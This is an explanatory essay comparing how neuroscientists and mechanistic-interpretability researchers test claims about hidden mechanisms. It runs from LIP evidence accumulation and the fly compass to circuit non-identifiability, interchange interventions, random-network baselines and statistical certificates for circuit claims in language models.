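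In 2019 Yang Zhou and David Freedman reported that silencing LIP did impair decisions, especially when the pattern the monkey was judging lay in the affected part of its visual field. In the usual task, the dots appear at the centre and only a target lies in the affected part. In 2022 Danique Jeurissen, Shadlen and colleagues found that silencing LIP on one side of the brain clearly biased the monkeys' choices. The biases faded within a session and shrank from one session to the next, although the cells were still inactive, suggesting that other areas were taking over.

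Katz and colleagues had argued against several forms of compensation because the lack of an effect was stable over trials and sessions, but rapid compensation could still have hidden an effect. The 2022 result makes rapid compensation plausible. It also limits what silencing can show. If a healthy brain can adjust within an hour to make the same decision without LIP, LIP may have been one accumulator among several, or an area that usually helps but is never essential.

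### Where the accumulator's predictions fail

Hurried decisions provide a useful test because different accounts predict different brain activity during them. The simplest drift-diffusion account is that hurrying lowers the bound, so the activity of cells that carry the total should reach a lower level before a hurried response than before a careful one. Hanks and colleagues tested this in *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP* (2014), recording 35 LIP cells while the monkeys worked quickly and 35 while they worked accurately. Activity reached about the same final level in both conditions. Under time pressure, the cells were more active from the start, regardless of the evidence, so their activity had to rise less to reach that level.

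Accumulation can still explain the result if separate groups of cells accumulate evidence for each answer, because raising both starting levels then shortens the climb as much as lowering both bounds would. The two versions predict the same behaviour, and only the recordings distinguish them. But Schall reports that three laboratories studied hurried and careful decisions in five parts of the brain, and none found robust evidence of the predicted change. In two of those areas, the cells that represent the evidence also changed, although the model predicts that they would not.

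Joshua Seideman and colleagues separated choosing a location from accumulating evidence in *A conflict between spatial selection and evidence accumulation in area LIP* (2022). Monkeys had to start responding before they saw the motion, so some choices were guesses and others were informed. When the monkeys had more time to use the evidence, they were much more accurate, but the LIP signal marking the chosen target was weaker. If that signal were the accumulated evidence, it should have been stronger. The urgent task may engage LIP differently from the usual one, but in that case the proposition linking LIP activity to evidence accumulation holds only for certain tasks.

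The brain may also keep several running totals of the evidence. In 2024 Brian DePasquale, Jonathan Pillow and Carlos Brody fitted accumulator models to three regions of the rat brain, in *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions*. The models accounted for between 68% and 91% of the variation in a typical cell's average response, depending on the region. But the accumulator differed for each region, and none matched the one that best described the rats' choices. One frontal region gave more weight to early evidence, while a deeper region weighed all of it almost equally. In 2025 Thomas Luo, Brody and colleagues found that rats' brain activity at first follows the incoming evidence and then runs largely under its own dynamics. They took this shift to mark the moment when the rat commits to a choice.

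The dispute is narrower than it was in 2016. Single-trial recordings strongly suggest that groups of LIP cells can carry a signal that drifts and wanders like x in the standard task. The silencing experiments make it unlikely that the decision forms only in LIP. Researchers still disagree about whether LIP accumulates the evidence or receives the result, and how far its role extends beyond this task.

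### A compass in the fly's brain

Neuroscientists have had more success with a circuit that tracks which way an animal is facing. In the 1990s theorists proposed a design to explain cells in rats that fire when the head points in a particular direction. The design arranges the cells in a ring, ordered by the direction at which each fires. Neighbouring cells excite one another and the network inhibits cells further away, so only one patch of activity, called a bump, can survive. The bump stays in place without input. Two further sets of cells, one for each direction of turn, receive activity from the ring and return it one place further along. If eight groups of cells represented directions 45 degrees apart, a 90-degree turn would move the bump two places.

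This theory used the ring only to arrange cells on paper, but the fruit fly's brain has something very close to it. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman imaged cells in a doughnut-shaped part of the brain while flies, with their heads held still, walked on a ball in front of a virtual scene. They saw a single bump of activity that moved around the doughnut as the fly turned. The bump kept following the fly's turns in the dark and stayed in place when the fly stood still.

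This showed only that the cells' activity tracked the fly's direction, and the cells might have been copying a direction computed elsewhere. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate cells at a different point on the ring. The old bump disappeared, and the new one remained after the light went off and then moved naturally as the fly turned. If the cells had been copying, the artificial bump should have vanished with the light. In the same year Jonathan Green and colleagues found the cells that shift the bump. Flies needed these cells to track their direction properly in the dark, and stimulating them moved the bump as predicted.

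Daniel Turner-Evans and colleagues then traced the circuit's connections with an electron microscope. They reported in 2020 that the circuit contains the core components of the proposed ring. They also found connections that nobody had predicted.

The ring theory was easier to test than the claim about x because it described how the parts should be connected, not just the signal they should produce. Testing was also easier in the fly because its brain is small and researchers can genetically target particular cell types. The results do not show that rats use the same wiring, since another circuit might also keep a single bump and move it.

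### A chip whose workings are known

Researchers usually can't check whether their methods have led them to the right account of a brain, because nobody knows the right account. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore tried the methods on a system that engineers already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in early home computers, and treated three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, as its behaviours.

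The researchers first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others kept all three games from starting. Some of the remaining 385 were necessary for only one game. Transistors form simple components such as adders, and a game won't start if it needs a component that no longer works. No transistor is specific to a game, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

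Correlations were misleading too. The switching of a few transistors correlated strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as a visual cell's firing may correlate with the brightness of an image. Yet those transistors do not represent brightness in any useful sense. Jonas and Kording also applied methods for finding rhythms, influence between regions, and patterns shared by many transistors. They found real structure, including signs of the clock that keeps the chip in step, but nothing that would have shown a newcomer how the chip processes information.

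As Jonas and Kording accepted, a brain differs from this chip in important ways. The chip can run any program, so there is little reason to expect any part of it to specialise in one game, whereas damage to MT specifically impairs judgements of motion. Most brains can also lose a single cell without noticeable effect. The methods might therefore work better on brains than on the chip.

Exploring a system also differs from testing a model of it. Jonas and Kording mostly looked for patterns without a hypothesis about what the parts compute. Someone who suspected that a group of transistors adds two numbers could set the inputs to 2 and 3, check for 5 at the output, then change one input and check again. The fly researchers' approach was closer to this kind of test. Jonas and Kording's study is strong evidence against concluding that a part is "for" a behaviour because the behaviour stops without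 it, but much weaker evidence against testing a specific prediction about what the part does.

### Good predictions from the wrong dynamics

Researchers can also avoid choosing between ramps and jumps in advance by fitting a model flexible enough to describe either, as well as many other possibilities. They then check how well it predicts recordings they did not use to fit it. In 2020, the neuroscientists Mikhail Genkin and Tatiana Engel tested whether a model that passes this check also has the right dynamics.

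Genkin and Engel's models work like a ball rolling over a landscape while something shakes it. A steady slope produces a noisy ramp. Two valleys separated by a ridge produce a jump, because the ball stays in one valley until a large enough shake sends it over. Genkin and Engel generated artificial spikes from a landscape they had chosen, then fitted a flexible model to the spikes to recover the landscape. Many of the fitted models predicted new data equally well, but their landscapes had the wrong shape. Engel told Nautilus that such models can have features "that are not present in the system at all".

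The usual check misses these errors because a small extra valley may hardly change the predicted spikes. Genkin and Engel therefore fitted models separately to different samples of the data and compared the landscapes. Real features should appear in each sample, while features that come from noise should differ. This method recovered the correct landscape from the artificial data and gave similar landscapes for different samples of recordings from monkeys' visual cortex.

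But agreement between samples doesn't rule out an error that all the fitted models share. If the true process involves two changing quantities and every model allows only one, the models fitted to different samples may all produce the same wrong landscape.

Genkin, Engel, Chandrasekaran and colleagues applied a similar approach to monkeys' decisions in 2025, using recordings from the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. They found that cells with very different firing patterns could all be responding to a single changing quantity, which also predicted the choice. Its landscape suggested an attractor, in which activity settles into one of two stable states, rather than simple accumulation of evidence at a constant rate. Such a model can combine gradual change with a final commitment, so a researcher who compared only a pure ramp with a pure jump would have chosen a wrong model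 whichever one fit better.

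## Does reading every unit of a neural network single out one explanation?

Neuroscientists can record only some of the cells in LIP, and the drugs and electric currents they use affect many cells at once. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have neither limitation. A network is a large calculation made up of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives from earlier units by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. A researcher can read the value of every unit, change any of them, and repeat the run exactly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares this to a physicist being able to see and move every atom.

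If the earlier disputes arose only from missing data, they should disappear when every unit can be read. But how to interpret the values remains uncertain, and several interpretations may fit them.

### Circuits and interchange interventions

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the algorithm a network has learned and where in the network it runs. They often look for a circuit, a subset of units and connections that produces a given behaviour.

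Consider a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has three units between the inputs and the output:

- U is 1 if at least one input is 1.
- V is 1 only if both inputs are 1.
- W always has the same value as U but has no connection to the output.

The output is 1 when U is 1 and V is 0. To test a proposed circuit, a researcher deletes everything outside it and runs what is left. Without W, the network still gives the right answer for all four pairs of inputs, so U and V form a perfect circuit. If the researcher also deletes V, the network wrongly gives 1 when both inputs are 1, an error rate of 25%.

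This test shows which units are enough to produce the behaviour, but not what they compute. For that, researchers can use an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the source, and record a unit's value. They then run it on another input, the base, but replace the unit's value with the recorded one.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the rest of the network uses U as an indicator of whether at least one input is 1. On the base input (0, 0), the output is normally 0. If the researcher replaces U's value with the 1 it has on (1, 0), the output becomes 1. The hypothesis predicts this, because the network should now behave as if at least one input, but not both, were 1.

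Interchange accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network does what the hypothesis predicts. Four possible inputs make 16 pairs. The hypothesis is correct on all 16 when applied to U but on only 11 when applied to W, because changing W never changes the output. Recordings alone could not have told the two units apart, since W copies U perfectly.

### Searching every explanation of a tiny network

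In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such tests leave only one explanation. They trained networks small enough for a computer to try every candidate explanation. Their main example had two layers of three units each between input and output, and it computed XOR perfectly.

They first searched for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agreed with the unit's activity. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

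They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for units that could carry each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So even with full access to the network, neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

The differences between the counted explanations vary greatly in importance. Méloux and colleagues list some of the explanations for a second XOR network in full, and two of the algorithms differ only in their labels. One labels a certain unit "both inputs are 1", and the other labels the same unit "not both inputs are 1", with the values swapped. This difference is as harmless as measuring the drift-diffusion model's running total in a different unit.

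Experiments could probably break other ties between readings. Two of the listed readings differ only in the gate at the output. In one, the output unit reverses the value of an earlier unit, P. In the other, it turns on when P is off and a neighbouring unit, Q, is on. The readings disagree only when P and Q are both off, which none of the four inputs causes. An experimenter could force both units off and observe the output, but the search compared readings only with the network's normal activity.

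Interchange interventions are a stricter test, and they left far fewer candidates. This second network had 59 perfect circuits, with 114,230 readings in total. Of the 56 formulas for XOR the team tried on it, only four passed the interchange test, in 12 mappings. Some of these mappings still differ in substance. For example, two of them place the OR gate in different units of the first layer.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As layer size increased from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit figures are underestimates because the team skipped the largest circuits and any gate spread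 over several units.

By contrast, when Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute more logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and didn't change significantly after that. A likely reason is that a network that computes more gates has fewer spare units that could carry out the steps of a rival explanation.

More thorough training helped only a little. Training on noisy inputs roughly halved the number of perfect circuits, but each circuit had so many more readings that the total number of readings more than doubled. The team also found several explanations in untrained networks that computed a gate by chance.

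To see whether the problem was confined to logic gates, they trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. That count applies to the whole network only if the earlier layers also contain a valid circuit. The earlier layers as a whole would meet the paper's definition of a circuit, but few people would call that an explanation.

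It is hard to know what these results imply for large language models. XOR has only four inputs, so many different algorithms agree on all of them. A language model must handle a wide variety of text, which may rule out most of the competing algorithms, but it also has far more units. The experiments suggest that harder tasks reduce the ambiguity and larger networks increase it, but they don't show which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may disappear at scale, but argue that anyone who expects this should show why. That is a reasonable demand, though it isn't evidence that the problem persists.

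### When any mapping is allowed

In the XOR example, each step of the algorithm had its own unit. In larger networks, a step may be spread over many units. Atticus Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, which looks for directions in a layer's activity. A direction is a weighted combination of units, so this kind of mapping is linear. But causal abstraction, the general theory behind interchange interventions, doesn't require mappings to be linear.

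In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel proved that, without that restriction and under assumptions they considered reasonable, any network can match any algorithm, so a perfect match would give no information about the network.

If each input produces a different pattern of activity in some layer, an unrestricted mapping can work like a lookup table. Each pattern identifies one input, and that input determines the value of the algorithm's intermediate step, so the mapping can assign that value to the pattern.

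Interventions don't reveal this problem. When a researcher changes a step in the algorithm, the change determines which output the network should produce. The mapping only has to translate the change into some pattern of activity that makes the rest of the network produce that output. If suitable patterns exist for every output, interchange accuracy is 100%. The mapping has then done the algorithm's computation, much as the translation between pictures and descriptions did the computation in Anderson's theorem.

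Sutter and colleagues also tried this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Although the models could not do the task, flexible mappings matched them with 100% interchange accuracy to an algorithm that solves it.

A researcher can restrict the mapping to be linear. A linear mapping usually can't act as a lookup table, so a good match is more surprising and is stronger evidence for the explanation. A researcher can also fit the mapping on some inputs and test it on others, where a pure lookup table would fail. But a flexible mapping might pass this test by learning a general rule that the network itself doesn't follow.

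Each restriction is also an assumption about how networks store information. If a network stores a step in a way that no linear mapping can read, a search limited to linear mappings will miss it. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be. Restrictions also don't guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues allowed only very simple mappings from units to gates and still found many that worked.

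### Interventions that use a dormant pathway

Even a linear mapping can mislead. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed how in 2023, using a toy network that copies a number x from input to output, with three units between them.

| Unit | Value | Weight on the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | x | 1 |

Unit 3 alone determines the output. Unit 1 contains x but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose a researcher tests the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The base input is 0, so all three units are 0. The source input is 1, so the units are 1, 0 and 1.

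The source activity's component along the chosen direction is 0.5 in unit 1 and 0.5 in unit 2. Putting it into the base run sets the three units to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The source input produces the same output, and this match holds for any other pair of inputs. The chosen direction therefore has perfect interchange accuracy, although it leaves out the only unit that normally carries x to the output.

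The intervention uses information from unit 1 to activate unit 2, a pathway that is dormant when the network runs normally. Makelov and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion" and also reported examples in language models.

Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues disagreed in 2024, arguing that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it would also include explanations that most people find sensible. They attributed the examples in language models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their mappings. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group also defended the method by arguing that its explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the network.

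Méloux and colleagues think the debate is resolved once each side states its goals. That seems right for control but not for mechanism. In the toy network, changing the activity along the chosen direction changes the output, so the direction can be used to control it, but the claim that the network uses unit 2 to copy x is still false.

The second claim can be tested by checking whether any input produces the same pattern as the intervention. No input produces 0.5, 0.5, 0, because unit 2 never changes by itself. The intervention therefore fails Craver, Glennan and Povich's requirement that it match what the input does, and warming an axon by several degrees fails it too. The check is harder in a large network, because nobody can run every input, and an intervention may produce unusual activity without using a dormant pathway.

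### Explanations of random networks

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the activity seemed related to the photographs. With so many places to test, some will look significant by chance unless the researcher corrects for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on artificial networks has a similar problem. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an analysis should not find a learned mechanism in it, but several popular methods find plausible explanations in such networks. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's answer, can look convincing even when the weights are random. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into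 separate "features", find apparently meaningful ones in untrained language models.

The paper's first remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and count how many do at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of random copies that do as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

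The paper applies this test to probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from a network's internal activity. The probes had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activity of BERT, a widely used language model. They did much better than guessing in every layer, but they didn't do significantly better in any layer than probes trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, the probes trained on BERT beat those trained on the random copies only in the middle layers.

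Probes can succeed on a random network because it scrambles information about the words without destroying it. A third experiment shows how much of a probe's success can come from the input. The researchers tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of another language model, Pythia-160m, as it processed their names. The numbers that represent the words before the first layer accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network. Training therefore added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

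A network that does no better than its random copies may still contain the information. The comparison only weakens the case that training put it there. It also does nothing to choose between two explanations that both beat the random copies. The paper accepts that this test is a low bar, and distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the particular data or settings, or on uncorrected tests, as with the salmon.
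- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **A mismatch between measure and claim:** a probe shows that the network contains some information, for example, and the researcher concludes that the network uses it.

Better statistical methods reduce estimation error, and random copies expose many mismatches. Non-identifiability is harder to deal with, and the paper traces it to two causes. The first is underspecification, where the evidence is too limited to choose between explanations, as when several probes predict the same data equally well. The second is overdetermination, where the network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone.

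The paper gives a minimal example of overdetermination. Two units, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Deleting B leaves a perfect circuit, and so does deleting A, so three explanations pass the circuit test: A alone, B alone, and both together. A preference for small circuits rules out the last explanation, which is the correct one, and gives no reason to pick A over B, because the two units are exactly alike.

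An interchange intervention can distinguish between these explanations. If X is 0 and the researcher sets B to 1, the output becomes 1, whereas someone who thinks that only A matters would predict 0. Setting A to 1 likewise refutes the view that only B matters. Only the explanation that includes both units predicts every result.

Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for instance by limiting how complex a probe may be. To reduce overdetermination, they need more varied interventions. If at least one candidate explanation is perfectly accurate on every question, adding interventions can only shrink the set of perfectly accurate candidates or leave it unchanged.

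Finding the right intervention is difficult. In the example, the researcher already knew there were two pathways. In large networks, removing a component that seemed important sometimes has little effect because others compensate, much as other brain areas seem to have taken over when researchers silenced LIP. A backup pathway may also work only in certain contexts, so an experiment in the wrong context would miss it.

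### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists about explanations of networks. They argue that a network that does well on new inputs has learned some structure, which interpretability researchers are trying to extract. They call the ideal description of that structure the network's "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activity layer by layer, so matching the outputs alone is not enough.

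They defend this view by using the no-miracles argument twice. Networks make accurate predictions about new cases, which would be a coincidence if nothing inside them corresponded to the world. If a researcher's explanation then predicts the activity in each layer and survives interventions, that success would be another coincidence unless the explanation were at least roughly right. Their example is an account of how a small network adds numbers on a clock face.

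Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but their argument doesn't establish that. The success of one explanation doesn't show that an incompatible one would do worse. In the XOR networks, rival mappings had perfect scores. A realist could reply that those networks were too small, or that a fuller set of interventions would have eliminated all but one mapping. That happened with units A and B. It may also happen in larger networks, but it has to be shown case by case.

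In the pragmatist view that Méloux and colleagues describe, an explanation only has to help people predict and control the network, so having several is not a problem. They point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, with different underlying entities but the same predictions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view, but a more demanding one. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers a stated set of questions about the network. Researchers may choose the questions, but that choice determines which explanations answer them best. If several do equally well, researchers should report them all. The paper adds that the same standard applies to realists, because they can't claim to have found the true algorithm unless the evidence singles it out.

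However, a pragmatist can ignore a tie only if the rival explanations imply the same results for everything they plan to do. To predict the output from X, they can use A alone, B alone, or both. But if they want to switch the behaviour off by deleting A, they need to know about B, or the attempt will fail.

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) goes further from realism and bases explainable AI on van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. Its example is an imagined classifier that uses measurements of abalone, a kind of sea snail, to predict whether each one is old enough to harvest. Developers, fish farmers and auditors will all have questions about it. Instead of explaining each decision separately, the team keeps a record of the classifier's behaviour and a set of readable rules. Most simplified models of a network are allowed some mistakes on known cases,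 but these rules must reproduce every recorded decision. When a new decision conflicts with the rules, the team has to revise them. The team makes no claim about the classifier's hidden reasoning.

This is more modest than van Fraassen's position, because Müller and colleagues require agreement only with the available record, not with events nobody has observed. A bare list of past decisions would meet that requirement, so they also require rules that people can follow and a commitment to apply those rules to future cases. This standard may suit an auditor who wants to check how the classifier has treated different groups of abalone, but it doesn't guarantee how the classifier will behave in situations it has never encountered.

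The three views imply different responses to the same experiment. Suppose a researcher claims that A alone produces the output, and a colleague then sets B to 1 and sees the output change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would have to reject the claim as unfaithful because it leaves out part of the causal chain. On the pragmatic account, the claim fails if the researcher's stated questions included interventions on B, but holds if they concerned only normal outputs. Müller and colleagues might have a rule that the output equals X. They would revise the rule if their record included the experiment, but they would have no belief about A or B to give up.

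The views also differ in what would count against them as a whole. No single decision by the classifier could refute the approach of Müller and colleagues, since the team can always repair the rules. But the repairs might eventually make the rules too long for anyone to follow, which would defeat the purpose of the approach. A pragmatist should abandon a method if it does as well on random networks as on trained ones, or if none of the explanations it allows can answer the stated questions.

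Ayonrinde and Jaburi say their field depends on an assumption they call Explanatory Optimism. Its weaker version holds that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour. They don't argue that it is true, and they say that a convincing argument against it should make researchers reconsider their work. A network might rely heavily on concepts that no human could grasp, however well someone explained them. Even if that network had exactly one correct explanation, a complete record of its units would not help anyone understand it.

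## How claims about an AI system's internals are matched to evidence

Even a researcher who can read and alter every unit of a network has to decide which claims an experiment supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers often claim more than their methods can show. They propose sorting such claims using a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for reasoning about causes.

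### Three rungs of evidence

Suppose a language model answers some prompts politely and others rudely, and researchers suspect that activity in one layer causes the difference. The ladder separates three questions they could ask.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the activity predict which answers are polite? | Researchers can read politeness from this layer | The model uses this activity to decide how polite to be |
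| Intervention | Does changing the activity change how polite the answers are? | Changing it has this effect on the prompts tested | This is the only mechanism, or the effect extends to new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | Would this particular rude answer have been polite if the activity had been different? | The change would have worked for this prompt | The change would work for other prompts |

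Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one. For example, a network's internal activity may be associated with its answer only because an earlier layer influences both. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that between 2016 and 2019 researchers compiled a rich catalogue of information they could read from networks. They add that the field still has to consider carefully what the presence of this information shows.

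An average effect doesn't show how individual cases changed. Suppose a change raises the number of polite answers from 40 to 60 out of 100. It may have made 20 rude answers polite and left the rest alone, or it may have made 40 rude answers polite and 20 polite answers rude.

Researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one change, which makes the simplest counterfactuals much easier to check than in medicine, where doctors can't both treat and not treat the same patient. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable, which seems too pessimistic for claims about one change to one run. A claim that some component is necessary is harder to check, because researchers have to specify what else stays fixed, and another pathway may take over its function when it is removed.

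Even the right kind of evidence may not settle on a single explanation, because rival explanations may agree on every experiment tried so far. Joshi and colleagues compare this to trying to tell a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one before anyone has tested them with a magnet.

### How often the wording outruns the method

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study to find out how common the mismatch is. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and compared the rung of each claim's wording with the rung of its method. They treated "predicts" as a claim of association and "mediates" as a claim about an intervention. They put terms such as "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" on the top rung.

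Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) were worded more strongly than the method supported, usually by one rung. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 63%.

The figure is rough. The sample covered the main types of method but was not formally stratified, so it may not represent the field. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the first classifications under human oversight, and seven models then repeated them. Their agreement about the wording was 0.56 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), below the team's preset target of 0.6. When Opus 4.5 repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the figure fell to 41.9%. The annotators also put "may encode" on the same rung as "encodes".

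The paper classifies "encodes" inconsistently. Its checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim, but the annotators put "encodes" two rungs higher. If most researchers use the word in the weaker sense, many of the largest mismatches disappear.

Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could misunderstand papers, not how many findings are false. One of their examples is a paper that claimed to have fully worked out the algorithm a network had learned. The wording was stronger than the paper's method could support, but several groups have since replicated its findings.

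### What it costs to establish a claim

The ladder shows what kind of experiment a claim needs, but not how many times to run it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a recent preprint, offers a theory of how many runs are needed. It defines a certificate as a rule for deciding when to assert a claim. Whatever the true mechanism is, the rule has at most a probability α of asserting the claim when it is false.

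To certify a claim, researchers need data that would be surprising under every mechanism that makes the claim false. He and colleagues write D* for the average evidence that one trial gives against the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, assuming the best choice of experiments. If D* is 0, no number of trials can certify the claim. If it is larger, a test that is sure to certify the claim needs, on average,

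number of trials ≥ log(1/α) / D*

Suppose researchers claim that a certain set of units carries a network's answer. They test it with interchange interventions and claim that the output changes as predicted more than 90% of the time. The true rate is 94%, and they accept a 5% chance of error. The hardest alternative to rule out is a rate of exactly 90%, so

D* = 0.94 · ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 · ln(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.01023

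Since ln(1/0.05) is about 2.996, they need at least 2.996/0.01023, or about 293 interventions. In a network with this gap, He and colleagues' test typically took 1,280, partly because it had to search 42 candidate sets for one that worked. The minimum number of interventions rises steeply as the true rate approaches the threshold. It is about 1,260 when the true rate is 92% and about 5,230 when it is 91%.

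Two claims that sound alike can take very different amounts of testing to certify. He and colleagues studied six language models with the same design, testing which attention heads carried the answer to a simple question about names. Attention heads are components that move information from one word to another. In the original GPT-2 small, the best set of three heads worked 90.5% of the time, and certifying that three heads were enough took about 94,000 interventions. In another model, the best pair worked 97.5% of the time, and certifying that pair took 391 interventions.

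Researchers usually measure how well each circuit does on a batch of prompts and report the result. When the best circuit was half a percentage point below the threshold, this led to false claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates led to no false claims in 3,600 trials on the same models.

### Twin networks and the unfolding argument

He and colleagues also built a pair of networks for which D* is exactly 0 when researchers look only at behaviour. One is recurrent, meaning its four units feed back into one another. Each unit is meant to indicate whether an odd number of the other three are on. The other network is a chain in which each unit is meant to copy the one before it.

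The experimenter sets one unit and reads the output two steps later. Each copy in the chain is right 69.7% of the time. The output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, so the chance of a match is 0.697² + 0.303², or about 57.8%. In the recurrent network, the signal travels through all three other units, but their errors combine to give the same 57.8%, so more trials of this kind cannot distinguish the chain from the recurrent network.

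The networks still differ in their integrated information, written φ. It measures how much of its power to constrain its own past and next states a system would lose if it were cut into parts in the least damaging way. The recurrent network has a φ of 0.28 bits. The chain has a φ of 0 because its first unit receives nothing from the others, so the system loses none of this power when that unit is cut off from them. According to integrated information theory, a much-disputed theory of consciousness, consciousness consists in φ.

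In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues published the "unfolding argument". They pointed out that a recurrent network can be unfolded into one that has no feedback but behaves the same way. Integrated information theory implies that only the recurrent network could be conscious, but both networks would give identical reports about their experience. Doerig and colleagues concluded that theories of this type cannot explain consciousness.

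He and colleagues prove an exact version of the premise for the networks they study. Each recurrent network has a twin without feedback that has a φ of 0 and behaves the same at any chosen delay. But they reject the conclusion that nobody can tell the twins apart. In their example, recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

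That is a good answer to the objection that φ can't be measured, but it doesn't answer the whole argument. The recording shows which network is integrated, but not whether integration makes a network conscious. To test that, researchers need an independent sign of consciousness. If they rely on what a system reports, they can't distinguish the twins, because both give the same reports.

### Finding one circuit and ruling out smaller ones

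He and colleagues then tried their method on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were working out which of two people a sentence referred to, recalling a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model on each task, they searched for small sets of attention heads that carried the answer. They used a pilot to estimate how well each set worked, and registered their claims with a predicted cost before testing them on fresh prompts. A typical claim was that at most three heads are enough to change the answer as predicted more than 90% of the time.

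He and colleagues tested 223 claims and certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. In 89% of cases, the number fell within the range they had predicted. The paper's tables list 224 registered claims, and the missing one was probably skipped because the protocol excluded any claim that seemed likely to exceed the budget. They also certified claims about what refusals of harmful requests depend on in five of the models.

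The audits show that researchers can state a claim about a circuit and its price in advance, then test the claim with a known risk of error. They don't show that 99% of claims about circuits are true, because the team registered claims that the pilot had already suggested were true. The risk of error applies to each claim separately, so a few errors among the 220 claims are possible, but every certified set also passed the threshold on a further sample of prompts.

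Showing that some small circuit is enough for a task takes far fewer interventions than showing that no smaller one is. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 336 attention heads, He et al. needed only 100 interventions to certify that some set of three heads was enough for recalling capitals, because they had to find only one such set. To certify that no pair was enough, they had to rule out all 56,280 pairs, which took about 114,000 interventions.

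That is still only about two interventions per pair. If a pair worked 90% of the time, it would fail two tests in a row only 1% of the time, so two failures are enough to dismiss it. Testing many pairs doesn't increase the risk of error, because the claim is false only if at least one pair works, and the researchers would have to dismiss that pair by bad luck to miss it.

In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of certificate together determined the exact size of the smallest circuit. Three Qwen2.5 models recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the middle-sized one needed two heads while the smaller and larger ones needed three.

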